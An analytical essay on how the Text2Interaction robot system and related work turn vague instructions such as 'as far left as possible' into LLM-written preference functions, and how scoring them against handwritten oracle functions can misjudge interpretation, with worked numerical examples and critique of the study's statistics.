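Nothing in the procedure ensures that F is calibrated. The LLM receives no record of placements that users accepted or rejected, so it has no data to support an estimate that half of them would accept an object 5 cm to the left of the blue box. A direct test would be to show people many placements and compare each placement's approval rate with its value under F. The oracle preference functions can't replace this test because they are also handwritten estimates.

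Even a calibrated F would hide something the robot needs to know. Imagine that the prompt doesn't define left, and that the LLM considers the robot's left 60% likely and the user's left 40% likely. The correct function is then a weighted average:

F = 0.6 · F(robot's left) + 0.4 · F(user's left)

The best spot at the robot's left end scores 0.6 and the best spot at the other end scores 0.4, so the planner makes a sensible guess and goes to the robot's left. But a box on the correct side and a little short of the edge could also score 0.6. One question to the user would settle which end they meant, but they might not have a definite answer about how close to the edge the box should be. The planner receives the same number in both cases, so it can't tell whether asking would help. The sample function for the blue box doesn't include even this much doubt, since it gives a single reading full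 weight.

Averaging also causes problems when a plan has several steps. Suppose the user wants two boxes far left and each viewpoint is equally likely. Putting both boxes at the same end satisfies the user with probability 0.5, and putting one at each end never does. If each step has its own averaged function, every placement scores 0.5, so both plans score 0.25. The second step's function could avoid this by checking where the first box went, but only if the LLM wrote it to reflect that both steps depend on the same viewpoint.

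### Requests unlike the examples

Thumm and colleagues found that the calibration assumption held when a new task was close in meaning to the examples in the prompt. Given the screwdriver handover as an example, the LLM wrote reasonable functions for "Hand me an ice cream" but failed on a request to fold a piece of paper into a square. The helper functions measure where objects are and which way they face, and neither measurement is much use for describing a fold.

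Ideally, the LLM would return an empty preference function for such a request, so that the system could detect that it had no usable reading. Instead, the LLM tends to make up a function. If that function runs and returns numbers between 0 and 1, the planner optimises them like any others. Thumm and colleagues suggest adding a check for unfamiliar requests and fine-tuning an LLM on a large set of preference examples.

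A check of that kind would probably miss "Place object A as far left of the table as possible." Like the test tasks that supplied the examples, this instruction asks the robot to arrange an object, but the system still struggled with it. Similarity to the examples may be enough for the LLM to choose the right kind of function but not the right numbers.

### Earlier systems that turned phrases into numbers

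In Liang and colleagues' system, the LLM writes a program that moves the robot directly, with no preference function and no planner to search for a better spot. One example in their prompt translates "toward the left" as a shift of 0.3, which is 30 cm. When asked to move a block "a bit to the right", the LLM wrote 0.1. It correctly inferred that "a bit" means less, but whoever wrote the prompt had set the scale. If the example had used 0.1, the LLM would presumably have written a smaller number for "a bit".

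Some superlatives need no such number. To find the leftmost of several points, the code in another of their examples takes the one with the smallest x coordinate. This works because the program has a complete list of candidates. There is no such list of spots on a tabletop, and the user has also left open which spots should count.

Liang and colleagues also measured how much the system depended on familiar instructions. On simulated spatial-reasoning tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, it succeeded in 89% of trials when the prompt could include both the type of instruction and details such as the objects. The rate fell to 73% when the details were new and to 62% when the type of instruction was new too. They acknowledge that the system assumes every instruction is feasible and that they can't tell in advance whether a response will be correct.

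Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, put a reward function between the words and the motion, as Text2Interaction later did with F. One LLM fills in a description of the desired motion from a template with blanks for numbers. A second LLM turns the description into code that sets the reward

R = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ).

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from one target, such as a desired body height. The function nᵢ turns that difference into a penalty, and wᵢ sets how much the penalty counts. An optimiser then searches for the motion with the highest total reward. Because the total is a sum, a good result on one target can make up for a poor result on another.

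When a user told Yu and colleagues' real robot arm to "Lift the apple", the reward code set a target height of 0.5 m, which the user had not specified. Yu and colleagues prompt the LLM to use its best judgement when it is unsure of a value and, with a few exceptions, never to leave one empty. They are therefore asking for the guessing that Thumm and colleagues list as a limitation, which is practical because an optimiser can't work towards a missing value. Prompts with the full set of rules also performed better than versions with most of them removed, although Yu and colleagues didn't test the rule about guessing separately. However, the resulting code doesn't distinguish a height the user asked for from one the LLM made up.

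### What newer systems do differently

Generated code remains a common way to connect language to robot motion. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, still includes *Code as Policies* among its examples and says that code makes a plan's logic explicit and testable. It adds that reliability depends on the available functions and on explicit checks that the conditions for each step hold. Neither the functions nor the checks would show that 10 cm was a poor choice of distance.

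Some recent work measures how uncertain generated code is. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, has an LLM write a reward with several terms and gives each term an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − max(similarity of the text, similarity of the meaning).

The system measures similarity by comparing pieces of reward code, first as strings of characters and then with a network trained on code. When a term scores high, the LLM writes alternatives and the system keeps the most consistent one. An optimiser then adjusts weights and thresholds by testing them in simulation.

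This could catch careless or unusual code, but consistent code can still be based on the wrong reading. If every version of the function for "far left" measures from the centre of the box, U will be low, even if the user cares about the free space to the right of the box. Tuning in simulation can show which threshold helps the robot learn a task, but it can't show how far left the user wanted the box.

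Other systems don't have the model write a scoring function. In *PRIMT* (2025), language models and vision-language models (which also accept images) judge the robot's behaviour against a short description of the task, and the robot learns from those judgements. Nobody has to write down a distance, but descriptions such as "to sweep the object into the target area" leave much the same details open. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), a vision-language model sets the parameters of the movement itself, and the instruction serves only as an implicit reward. On 31 real tabletop tasks, this system succeeded 54% of the time without feedback from the user, compared with 35% for the best competing method. Its interpretation of "far left" would appear only in the movement, so there would be no threshold to inspect.

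*Masked IRL* (2025) gives the language model more evidence about what the user meant. The model, GPT-5, receives an instruction, a person's demonstration of the movement, and the shortest path between the same two points, and is asked to explain why the person didn't take the shortest path. If the instruction was "Stay away" and the demonstration curves away from the table, the model can rewrite the instruction as "Stay away from the table", and the system uses the clearer version to train its reward model. A demonstration of "far left" could show whether the user leaves a margin at the edge, but someone would have to provide that demonstration first.

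*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) comes closest to representing doubt between readings. It treats an underspecified instruction as a partially observable decision problem, in which the robot can't see the true state directly and keeps a probability for each possibility. One of the unknowns is what counts as success. The robot updates the probabilities as new camera images arrive, and the objective penalises both needless looking around and finishing too early. Such a robot could distinguish "60% the robot's left, 40% the user's left" from "slightly short of the edge", which a single value of F can't do. Looking around would help if it showed where the user was sitting, but it wouldn't reveal whether the user minds the books being moved.

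## How a different reading becomes a lower score

Since the planner can't detect a misreading, the loss shows up only when someone scores the result by the intended reading. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem for whole plans. If the instruction is "move all the dishes from the table to the sink" and there are two dishes, a language model can assign a high probability to a plan that moves only one. That plan can also be easy to carry out, but it fails the instruction.

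### Five readings of one instruction

This made-up example is simpler than the table with the books, so readers can check the numbers by hand. The table is 1 m wide, and the instruction is again "Place object A as far left of the table as possible." Let y be how many metres left of the table's centre the robot puts the object, from the robot's point of view. The left edge is at y = 0.50 and the right edge at y = −0.50.

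The arm is fully reliable in the middle of the table and less reliable near the edges:

Q(y) = 1 if |y| ≤ 0.40, and (0.50 − |y|) / 0.10 if |y| is between 0.40 and 0.50.

At y = 0.45, for example, half of all placements fail. The experimenter's oracle function rises steadily towards the left edge:

F*(y) = 2y for y from 0 to 0.50, and 0 on the right half.

The robot chooses the spot y with the highest Q(y) · F(y), and the experimenter scores that choice as Q(y) · F*(y). If several spots tie, the robot picks among them with equal probability, and the table gives the average score.

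| Reading | F | Where the object goes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left half" | 1 from y = 0 leftwards | 0 to 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Clearly left" | Rises from 0 at y = 0 to 1 at y = 0.30, then stays at 1 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.70 |
| "The nearer the edge the better" | 2y, the same as the oracle | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| "At the edge" | 1 from y = 0.45 leftwards | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| "The user's left" (the user faces the robot) | −2y on the right half | −0.40 | 0 |

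Even the oracle's own function scores only 0.80. F* reaches 1 at the edge, where Q is 0, so no plan can score 1. The product of F* and Q is highest at y = 0.40, where F* is 0.80 and Q is 1. One centimetre further left, F* rises to 0.82 but Q falls to 0.9, and the product drops to about 0.74. A system that scores 0.70 here is therefore only 0.10 below the best possible score.

"Left half" allows the best spot but gives the robot no reason to choose it. Q · F equals 1 everywhere from 0 to 0.40, while F* rises from 0 to 0.80 over that range, so F* averages 0.40. "Clearly left" has the same problem over a shorter range, where F* runs from 0.60 to 0.80.

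Real planners don't break ties this evenly. Text2Interaction learns its policies and Q functions with a method from *STAP* (Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022). The best-performing version of STAP's planner starts its search with candidates scattered around the action that the learned policy proposes. With a flat F, the object would tend to end up wherever the policy usually puts things. Small errors in the learned Q can also determine where the object goes. If Q were 1.00 at y = 0.40 and 0.99 everywhere else, "left half" would lead to the best spot and score 0.80. The same error at y = 0 would lead to a score of 0.

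Flat scoring causes similar losses in other fields. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) studied software that designs genetic circuits, sets of genes that compute a logical function inside a cell. A checker that tests only whether a circuit computes the right function gives every valid design the same top score. Flynn calculated that choosing one of those designs at random would lose, on average, 54% of the difference between the best and worst designs on a more detailed physical measure.

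"At the edge" fails in a different way. Its spot scores 0.90 on F*, better than the 0.80 of the oracle's own choice, but half the placements fail. An experimenter who ignored failures would rank "at the edge" first.

The reading "the user's left" produces a function with exactly the right shape and leads to a spot where the arm never fails. It scores 0 because the function is a mirror image of the one the experimenter had in mind.

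### A requirement the robot can't meet

An LLM could also take the instruction literally and write a function that equals 1 at y = 0.50 and 0 everywhere else. Q is 0 at y = 0.50 and F is 0 at all other positions, so their product is zero everywhere. Shooting fails, and the fallback to greedy search helps only if the LLM's next function is less strict. The system does at least detect that it has no acceptable plan.

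A planner that adds Q and F doesn't detect this. At every spot in the reliable middle of the table, from −0.40 to 0.40, Q is 1 and F is 0. At y = 0.50, Q is 0 and F is 1. Both totals are 1, so an impossible placement ties with placements the user doesn't want, including many on the wrong side of the table. Weighting F can't make y = 0.40 the sole winner, because a weight above 1 makes the impossible placement win and a weight below 1 leaves every spot in the reliable middle tied for first.

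For the five readings in the table, however, adding and multiplying lead to the same spots. The choice between them matters when F and Q strongly conflict, and neither method corrects a wrong reading.

Adding up the scores of individual steps becomes riskier as plans get longer. Agia and colleagues compare two plans of ten skills each. One has nine Q values of 1 and one of 0, and the other has ten Q values of 0.9. Both add up to 9, but the first plan is certain to fail, while the second succeeds about 35% of the time if the steps are independent. The same arithmetic applies to F, so a plan that satisfies the user at nine steps and does something unacceptable at the tenth would score as high as one that is nearly right throughout.

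*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in a reward function that an LLM wrote for a simulated walking robot. The LLM chose the right three quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but added them together. A robot that stood still at the right height collected half the available reward. The benchmark's own reward prevents this by multiplying its terms.

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) explains why a weighted sum can't guarantee that one goal takes priority over another. Because the weights are finite, enough improvement on the less important goal can always make up for a loss on the more important one. A fixed weight works only if the designer knows how much each goal can vary. Their example is a delivery robot that should keep off the lawn unless the alternative is a curb it can't climb. A long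 route can build up a much larger penalty for crossing lawn than a short one, so a weight that gives the right priority on one route may fail on another.

Part of their method instead applies feasibility and preference in a strict order. It generates several candidate motions, keeps those whose feasibility is within a small tolerance of the best, and then chooses among them by preference. This suits a superlative such as "as far left as possible". In the constructed scene, the robot would keep the spots from −0.40 to 0.40 and then take the leftmost, which scores 0.80.

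This depends on having a graded preference, such as the remaining distance to the edge. With a function that equals 1 only at the edge, all the remaining spots would tie at 0, and a random choice among them would score 0.20 on average. Somebody also has to choose the tolerance. If it let Q fall to 0.9, the robot would go to 0.41 and score about 0.74. As Jia and How expected, a well-tuned fixed weight matched their method on a manipulation benchmark where the sizes of the costs stayed fairly constant. The strict order is most useful where those sizes vary.

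### The same plans under a different oracle

If the experimenter had understood the instruction as "clearly left" and had written that function as the oracle, the robot would still have produced the same five plans, because it never uses the oracle, but their scores would have been different.

To compare the results, let V*(y) = Q(y) · F*(y) be the score of a placement. If ŷ is the robot's choice, the gap is

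Gap(F, F*) = max V*(y) − E[V*(ŷ)],

where the maximum runs over all placements and E is the average over ties. For a plan with several steps, V* is the product of Q and F* across all of them. The gap can't be negative, because no placement beats the maximum.

| The robot plans by | Score if the oracle is "the nearer the edge the better" | Gap | Score if the oracle is "clearly left" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
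| "Left half" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| "Clearly left" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "The nearer the edge the better" | 0.80 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "At the edge" | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "The user's left" | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.0 |

"At the edge" scores higher than "left half" under one oracle and lower under the other. The robot and the LLM are the same in both cases, so the gap depends on the two functions together and doesn't measure how good the robot is.

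The gap also depends on which reading the robot uses and which one the user meant. A robot that plans by "clearly left" loses 0.10 if the user meant "the nearer the edge the better", but a robot that makes the opposite mistake loses nothing. Planning by "the nearer the edge the better" leads to y = 0.40, which also gets full marks under "clearly left" and "left half". A robot that can't tell which of these three readings the user meant could therefore plan by that one without losing points. It would still score 0 if the user meant "at the edge", where the best possible score is 0.5.

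Flynn found the same dependence in real design data. He defines fidelity regret as the best score on a reference measure minus the reference score of the design selected by a simulator that needs little compute, which has the same form as the gap. For one library of yeast genes, that simulator's choices fell short of the best score by an average of 11% of the available range when the reference was signal quality, and 80% when it was the burden on the cell's growth.

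In another test, Flynn scored the same choices against two references and found that whether a more intensive search helped depended on the reference. As the search intensified, average regret rose from 0.56 to 0.67 against growth burden but fell from 0.31 to 0.20 against how clearly the circuit's on and off states differed. Flynn warns that his references are also models, not measurements of whole circuits.

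### Overestimates and underestimates

Two functions can score the same position differently and still produce no gap. At y = 0.30, "clearly left" gives a score of 1 and "the nearer the edge the better" gives 0.60, yet a robot that plans by the second loses nothing when the user meant the first. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves an upper limit on the loss from optimising one reward function instead of another, and that limit depends on the distance between them. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the distance is large.

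Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show which differences matter. For the constructed scene, their bound simplifies to

Gap ≤ (best true score − best score the robot expects) + largest overestimate at any spot.

With "the nearer the edge the better" as the oracle, the best true score is 0.80. Under "left half", the robot expects a score of 1. Its largest overestimate is also 1, at the centre of the table, where the inferred score F is 1 and the true score F* is 0. The bound on the loss is therefore 0.80 − 1 + 1 = 0.80. A robot that chose the centre would lose the full 0.80, although the average loss over all the tied spots is 0.40.

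"At the edge" never overestimates a spot by more than 0.05. Its bound is 0.80 − 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.35, which equals its gap. Nearly all the loss comes from underestimating the good spots, because F is 0 everywhere to the right of 0.45.

Buckman and colleagues emphasise that overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. A single large overestimate can cause a large loss, because the planner looks for the highest score. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option gets a fair score. For example, a function that equals 1 from 0.38 to 0.40 and 0 everywhere else would be wrong about most of the table, but the robot would still score 0.78 on average. To be cautious, an LLM should therefore give low scores to spots it is unsure about, but also make sure that the arm can reliably reach at least one spot with a high score.

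### How often the robot picks the wrong reading

The average gap over many instructions depends on how often the robot picks a wrong reading and how large a gap each wrong reading causes. Suppose the user means "the nearer the edge the better" and two robots each get it wrong one time in ten. The average gap is 0.01 for the robot that always mistakes it for "clearly left" and 0.08 for the robot that always mistakes it for "the user's left".

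*Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for robots that infer a user's goal from brain signals. It compares the robot with an oracle that knows the goal, and for each pair of goals it defines the extra cost per time step of pursuing one when the user wants the other. Its mathematical guarantees assume that every wrong goal adds at least some minimum cost. That assumption is reasonable for separate targets in a room but not for readings of a phrase, because two readings can lead to the same spot.

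They also show that accuracy can be misleading. Two programs that decoded one person's brain signals were equally accurate in validation (35.1%), but the resulting losses on new data differed by a factor of 9.6. The programs differed in how well they separated the goals that were hardest to tell apart. Part of the difference in losses may be due to chance in the small validation set, because the programs' accuracy on the new data was 48.3% and 34.7%.

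### Wrong reading, wrong numbers, and errors in the planner or model

Knowing the size of a gap doesn't tell a designer what to fix. To separate the causes, compare the robot's actual choice ŷ with three other placements:

- y* is the best placement under the oracle.
- y_R is the placement the robot would choose if the LLM kept its reading but used the numbers that work best under the oracle.
- y_F is the placement the robot would choose with the LLM's function exactly as written, a perfect planner and the true Q.

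The gap is then the sum of three differences, with averages wherever spots tie:

Gap = [V*(y*) − V*(y_R)] + [V*(y_R) − V*(y_F)] + [V*(y_F) − V*(ŷ)].

A robot can lose score through a wrong reading of the instruction, wrong numbers within that reading, and errors in the planner or its learned models. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly divides a trained AI model's error into what the model can't represent, what the limited data didn't reveal, and what the optimiser failed to find. For systems that learn by imitation, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) uses one term for errors in the learned reward and another for errors in planning.

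The 0.80 lost by "the user's left" comes entirely from the wrong reading, and no choice of numbers can help as long as the function favours the right half of the table. Wrong numbers could account for all of the 0.10 lost by "clearly left", because F would be identical to the oracle's function if it reached 1 at 0.50 instead of 0.30.

Some cases are harder to classify. "Left half" and "at the edge" describe different goals, but in code they are the same threshold function with a different number. Let t be the threshold. With "the nearer the edge the better" as the oracle, the score is

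t + 0.40 if t is between 0 and 0.40, and 20t(0.50 − t) if t is between 0.40 and 0.50.

The best threshold is 0.40 m. Setting it 5 cm too low, at 0.35 m, reduces the score from 0.80 to 0.75, while setting it 5 cm too high, at 0.45 m, reduces it to 0.45. An LLM with a rough estimate of where the arm becomes unreliable would do better to choose a threshold that is slightly too lenient. A bad threshold can be classified as either a wrong reading or a wrong number, but in practice a designer needs to know whether adjusting the numbers would be enough.

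Wrong numbers are a known weakness of reward functions written by LLMs. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the terms an LLM chooses usually make sense for the task, but that their sizes aren't guaranteed to be compatible. Even with the right terms, badly tuned weights severely reduce performance. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) addresses this by having the LLM write the form of the function and leave every number adjustable. A second procedure then fits the numbers to rankings of the robot's behaviour. For "far left", this could replace an arbitrary threshold with a better one, provided the rankings reflect what the user wants. It couldn't change the robot's left to the user's left unless the form of the function allowed for both.

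Errors in the learned models can look like a wrong reading. Suppose the LLM writes the oracle's function, but the learned Q wrongly predicts that the arm is fully reliable up to 0.45. The planner then chooses y = 0.45, where half the placements fail, and scores 0.45. "At the edge" produced the same position and score. Someone looking only at the table afterwards couldn't tell whether the robot had misread the instruction or overestimated its arm's reliability. They would have to inspect F or rerun the planner with a better Q.

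This third part of the gap can also be negative. In the earlier example, a 1% error in Q happened to lead "left half" to the best spot, which cancelled out the effect of the flat function.

The size of such errors depends on how familiar the situation is. Agia and colleagues compared their planner, which relies on learned models, with one that tested candidate plans in the simulator. On two fairly simple tasks, their planner almost matched the simulator-based planner's success rate and was about 10,000 times faster. Even the simulator-based planner didn't solve every case, because 1,000 candidates were sometimes too few. When the scene included stacked or tipped-over blocks, which the training data lacked, discarding the plans with the most uncertain Q values improved success considerably. Placements at the edge of a table may cause a similar problem if the training records contain few of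 them.

In Thumm and colleagues' comparison, the oracle agent multiplies F* by the same kind of learned Q that Text2Interaction uses. Errors in Q therefore affect both agents, and the difference between their scores comes mainly from their preference functions. The errors don't cancel completely, because a tiny error in Q can determine which spot Text2Interaction picks when F is flat and the spots are tied, but it barely affects the oracle when F* has a clear slope.

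## What the Text2Interaction experiments found

Thumm and colleagues scored their system's plans in simulation with their own oracle preference functions, F*, and asked 18 people to judge the system running on a real robot. The remark about "as far left as possible" comes from the simulation, where no user judged the placements.

### The simulation study

The experimenters wrote 15 tasks in which a simulated robot arranges objects. Each task has an instruction, a fixed sequence of primitives and a set of oracle functions. They ran three trials per task with the LLM gpt-4-0125-preview, using a new prompt each time with three worked examples drawn at random from the other 14 tasks. They then ran each of the 45 trials 100 times from random starting positions, for a total of 4,500 runs per planning method.

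The 100 runs within a trial all use the same preference functions, so they show how well the planner works from different starting scenes. Only the three trials per task show how the LLM's code changes with the examples in its prompt, and three is a small sample of the 364 ways to choose three examples from 14. If one other task also asked for an extreme position and would have helped the LLM with "as far left as possible", that task would have a 21% chance of appearing in any one prompt and a 49% chance of appearing in none of the three prompts.

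The examples also included solutions the experimenters had written by hand, so the LLM could pick up their habits, such as how many centimetres they usually allowed between a score of 0 and a score of 1. An ordinary user wouldn't share those habits, so F* was probably an easier standard to meet than that user's wishes. The system struggled with the vague instruction despite this help.

### The four agents

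The study compared four agents, which differ in the quantity the planner maximises.

| Agent | Quantity maximised |
|---|---|
| Oracle | ∏ₜ Qₜ · F*ₜ |
| Baseline 1 (Text2Motion) | ∏ₜ Qₜ |
| Baseline 2 | Σₜ (Qₜ + Fₜ) |
| Text2Interaction | ∏ₜ Qₜ · Fₜ |

Baseline 1 leaves out preferences, so it shows how well a robot scores when it optimizes only for success. Baseline 2 adds the terms instead of multiplying them, and the oracle agent uses the experimenters' functions in place of the LLM's.

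An earlier version of the paper gives a pair of numbers for each of the three screwdriver handover plans. The numbers correspond, in order, to the plan's two steps, a pick and a handover.

| Plan | Q | F | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 | Text2Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, but the handle is hard to take | 1.0, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pleasing, but the pick fails | 0, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
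| Acceptable and possible | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.08 |

(The paper gives 0.18, but the Q values multiply to 0.12.) The first plan has an 80% chance of success but scores zero on preference, so Text2Interaction picks the last plan, which has only a 12% chance. Taking preferences into account can therefore greatly reduce reliability, and the simulation shows how much it fell in practice.

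### Results

Thumm and colleagues report that Text2Interaction succeeded about as often as both baselines or more often, and that its preference scores were significantly higher, but on their project page they describe high preference values with "only minor reductions of success rate". The LLM's code ran without errors in all 45 trials, and on the project page they call the functions suitable "for most tasks".

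The paper shows the averages as bars with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't give the values in its text. The earlier version, which covered ten tasks and 30 trials, describes the system as twice as preferable as the baseline, with the same success rate.

The chart's second group of bars, labeled "Human preference" and given as a probability in percent, shows the average value of F*. No person judged the placements, so the bars would match the share of satisfied users only if the experimenters' functions were calibrated. The height of the bars also depends on how strict those functions are. An object 5 cm to the left of the blue box scores 0.5 if full marks start at 10 cm and 1 if they start at 5 cm. Comparing the agents with each other is therefore safer than interpreting any one bar as an approval rate.

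The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results and recalculates the average. The paper doesn't specify whether it resampled tasks, trials or single runs, and the choice can greatly change the width of the intervals. If the scores of single runs had a standard deviation of 0.4, treating all 4,500 runs as independent would give an interval of about 1 percentage point either way. But runs of the same task resemble each other, so an estimate of how the system would do on new instructions is based on only 15 tasks. If the task averages had a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval would be about 15 points either way.

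### The sentence about vague preferences

Thumm and colleagues write that Text2Interaction "mainly struggled with vaguely communicated preferences". Their only example is the instruction about object A. They attribute the "natural discrepancy" between the system and the oracle to the many ways that instruction can be read.

They present this as an empirical observation but give little evidence for it. They don't report how many of the 15 instructions were vague or whether all three trials of this one fell short. Neither the main text nor the appendices include the task's oracle function or scores for individual tasks. The function may be in the code that Thumm and colleagues released with the published paper. The earlier version had the same sentence with the same example, and they added five tasks without naming a second case.

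The averages can't show how well each method did on this instruction, because each task makes up only one fifteenth of an average. If Text2Interaction scored 0.4 on this instruction, the oracle agent scored 0.8, and the two were equal on every other task, their overall averages would differ by less than 3 percentage points.

The explanation is plausible because the phrase leaves so much open, but the study didn't test it, and other causes could produce the same low score. For example, the helper functions don't return sizes, so unless the scene description in the prompt included the table's width, the LLM had to guess where the left edge was. A function based on a wrong guess would score badly even if the LLM had inferred the experimenter's goal correctly.

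To separate these explanations, the experimenters could run the same scene with a precise instruction, such as "Place object A with its centre 5 cm from the left edge of the table", and write the oracle to match. If the gap disappeared, the original wording would be the likely cause. If it remained, the problem would lie in the LLM's information about the scene, its code or the planning. The sentence identifies a type of instruction worth studying, but it doesn't establish how much vagueness lowers the score or how often.

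### The user study

For the other experiment, Thumm and colleagues had a Franka Research 3 robot arm pick up a screwdriver from a desk and hand it to a participant. Of the 18 participants, 16 had previous experience in robotics. Each of them went through four stages:

1. The experimenters demonstrated three settings of the safety controller, and the participant chose one. Half chose the intermediate setting, half chose the expert one, and nobody chose the slowest.
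2. The robot handed over the screwdriver using baseline 1, which ignores preferences about motion.
3. The robot used Text2Interaction with preference functions prepared in advance. The experimenters had written the instruction, which asked for the handle to point towards the user.
4. The participant gave an instruction in their own words. The LLM wrote new preference functions, and the robot performed the handover without any further training.

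The main results, converted into numbers of people, are as follows.

| Statement | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|
| Text2Interaction integrates preferences into the robot's plan | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| I preferred the predefined instruction to the baseline | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| I preferred my own instruction to the predefined one | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Communicating my preferences was easy | 15 of 18 (83%) |

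After each of the last three stages, participants also rated the robot on five qualities, using a five-point scale. The experimenters compared the ratings with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the same people tend to give higher ratings in one condition than in another. A small p-value means a difference as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the condition had no effect.

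| Quality | Predefined instruction against baseline | Own instruction against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | p ≤ 0.005 | No result given |
| Cooperativeness | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.005 |
| Trustworthiness | p ≤ 0.05 | No result given |
| Comfort | p ≤ 0.025 | p ≤ 0.025 |
| Accurate perception of the user's goals | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.025 |

Making ten comparisons raises the probability that at least one will show a difference by chance. A strict correction would require p ≤ 0.005 for each, and only two of the eight reported results certainly meet that threshold. But all eight favour Text2Interaction, and 17 of 18 people preferred it to the baseline, a result very unlikely to be due to chance.

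The preference for people's own instructions is less certain. If each participant had been equally likely to agree or disagree, 12 or more of the 18 would agree about 12% of the time. The order of the stages may also have mattered, because participants gave their own instruction after watching the robot hand over the screwdriver handle-first. They knew what it could do and could ask for an improvement. Some may simply have liked seeing the robot follow their own words.

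In stage 4, unlike in the simulation, the person who gave the instruction still judged the result, so nobody had to define "comfortable" in advance. A participant could reject a handover that scores 1 under every function the experimenters would think to write, or be happy with one that an oracle would mark down. The often-quoted 94% is from stage 3, where participants judged the experimenters' instruction.

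Neither stage is much of a test of vague wording. In the paper's running example, the user asks the robot to make sure "that I can comfortably grab it", without saying what comfort requires. The predefined instruction in the study also mentions comfort, but it specifies which way the handle should point, and one of the helper functions measures that. So the experimenters had already made the vague part measurable. Some participants may have given vague instructions of their own, but the paper doesn't list what they asked for. Most of them also knew robots, which may have made them better than average at choosing words a robot can use.

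An experiment on vagueness could combine the two designs. Participants would ask the robot in their own words to put an object as far left as possible, watch where the robot puts it, and then move it to where they wanted it. The distance they move it would measure the mismatch for each person without an oracle function.

### Whether a shortfall against the oracle is an error

A handwritten oracle gives the same placement the same score every time, so a difference between two agents can't come from a judge who was tired or changed their mind. It also takes almost no effort to run. Human judges would have to score 18,000 placements, 4,500 for each of four agents, and do so again after every change to the system.

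For many instructions, it also hardly matters who writes the function. For "Place the object left of the blue box", almost anyone would give zero to an object on the right. Two authors might disagree about whether full marks should start at 5 or 10 cm, but they would agree about which plans fail badly.

"As far left as possible" is different because people writing an oracle function could reasonably disagree about which spot is best, and the experiments use one group's reading for every user. On the project page, Thumm and colleagues call the oracle functions "true preference functions" and "ground truth". Yet the paper calls the discrepancy on this instruction natural, which suggests that the LLM's reading could be legitimate too. If so, the score measures how far the LLM's reading is from the experimenters' but doesn't show which is closer to what a user would want. Benchmark checkers that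 reject reasonable readings raise the same problem.

Another instruction in the paper's appendix shows how a single function could give a good plan a low score. A user says, "I do not want to get hit by the tip of the screwdriver." Thumm and colleagues describe two ways to respect this. The robot can keep the tip facing away from the user throughout the handover, or it can use a controller that guarantees a full stop before any collision, in which case the tip needs to face away only at the end. An oracle that checks the tip's direction at every moment would accept the first plan and fail the second, although neither lets the tip hit the user. This couldn't happen in the simulation study, where the controller settings were fixed in advance, but a robot in use could choose either plan.

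A person's standards can also change with the situation. Thumm and colleagues suggest that a user may be very strict about where the tip points if the robot moves fast and is allowed to touch them, but much more relaxed if it moves carefully. A function written for one speed would not match the same user's standards at another.

A low score can still reflect a clear error. The prompt defines which direction is left, so a robot that put object A at the right end of the table would have been wrong under any reading the prompt allows. But if the robot stopped 5 cm short of the edge to keep the object safe, many users would have wanted that. F* can give a low score in both cases, so the score alone doesn't distinguish an error from a reasonable choice.

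One way to distinguish them is to measure how well people do on the same test. Several people who haven't seen F* could each write a preference function for the instruction, or describe one for a programmer to write. The same planner would then use their functions, and the comparison would be

Excess gap = Gap(F, F*) − average of Gap(Fᵢ, F*),

where F is the LLM's function and Fᵢ is the function of person i. Suppose the LLM's gap is 0.30. If the people's average gap is 0.28, the LLM agrees with the experimenters about as well as another person would, and there is little reason to call its function wrong. If the people's average is 0.05, most people understood the instruction as the experimenters did, and the LLM missed something.

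A small excess gap wouldn't mean that users are satisfied, though. Suppose half of all users want a safety margin at the edge, the other half want none, and each group rejects what the other wants. A robot that is given only the words can satisfy at most half of them, however well it interprets English. To do better, it needs information about the particular user, which an average over users can't supply.

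It was therefore reasonable for Thumm and colleagues to use the oracle for their main purpose, comparing four agents on a range of mostly clearer instructions. But the oracle is weak evidence about the one instruction where they report that it disagreed with the system for a natural reason.

### The remedies Thumm and colleagues propose

Thumm and colleagues suggest three improvements, two for requests that differ too much from the examples in the prompt and one for information that users convey without words. They don't present any of these as a solution to vague wording.

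A detector for unfamiliar requests could catch the paper-folding request but would probably miss "as far left as possible", which resembles the examples. Detecting vagueness would require a different check, such as whether several attempts by the LLM lead to placements that are far apart.

Fine-tuning the LLM on a large set of instructions and preference functions could teach it what people usually mean by vague wording such as "far left", depending on who supplied the examples. If the experimenters wrote them all, the LLM would learn the experimenters' interpretation, and its score against F* would rise even if users were no happier with the result. Examples from many people would better show the most common interpretation and how much people differ, but they still wouldn't show what a particular user wants when people disagree.

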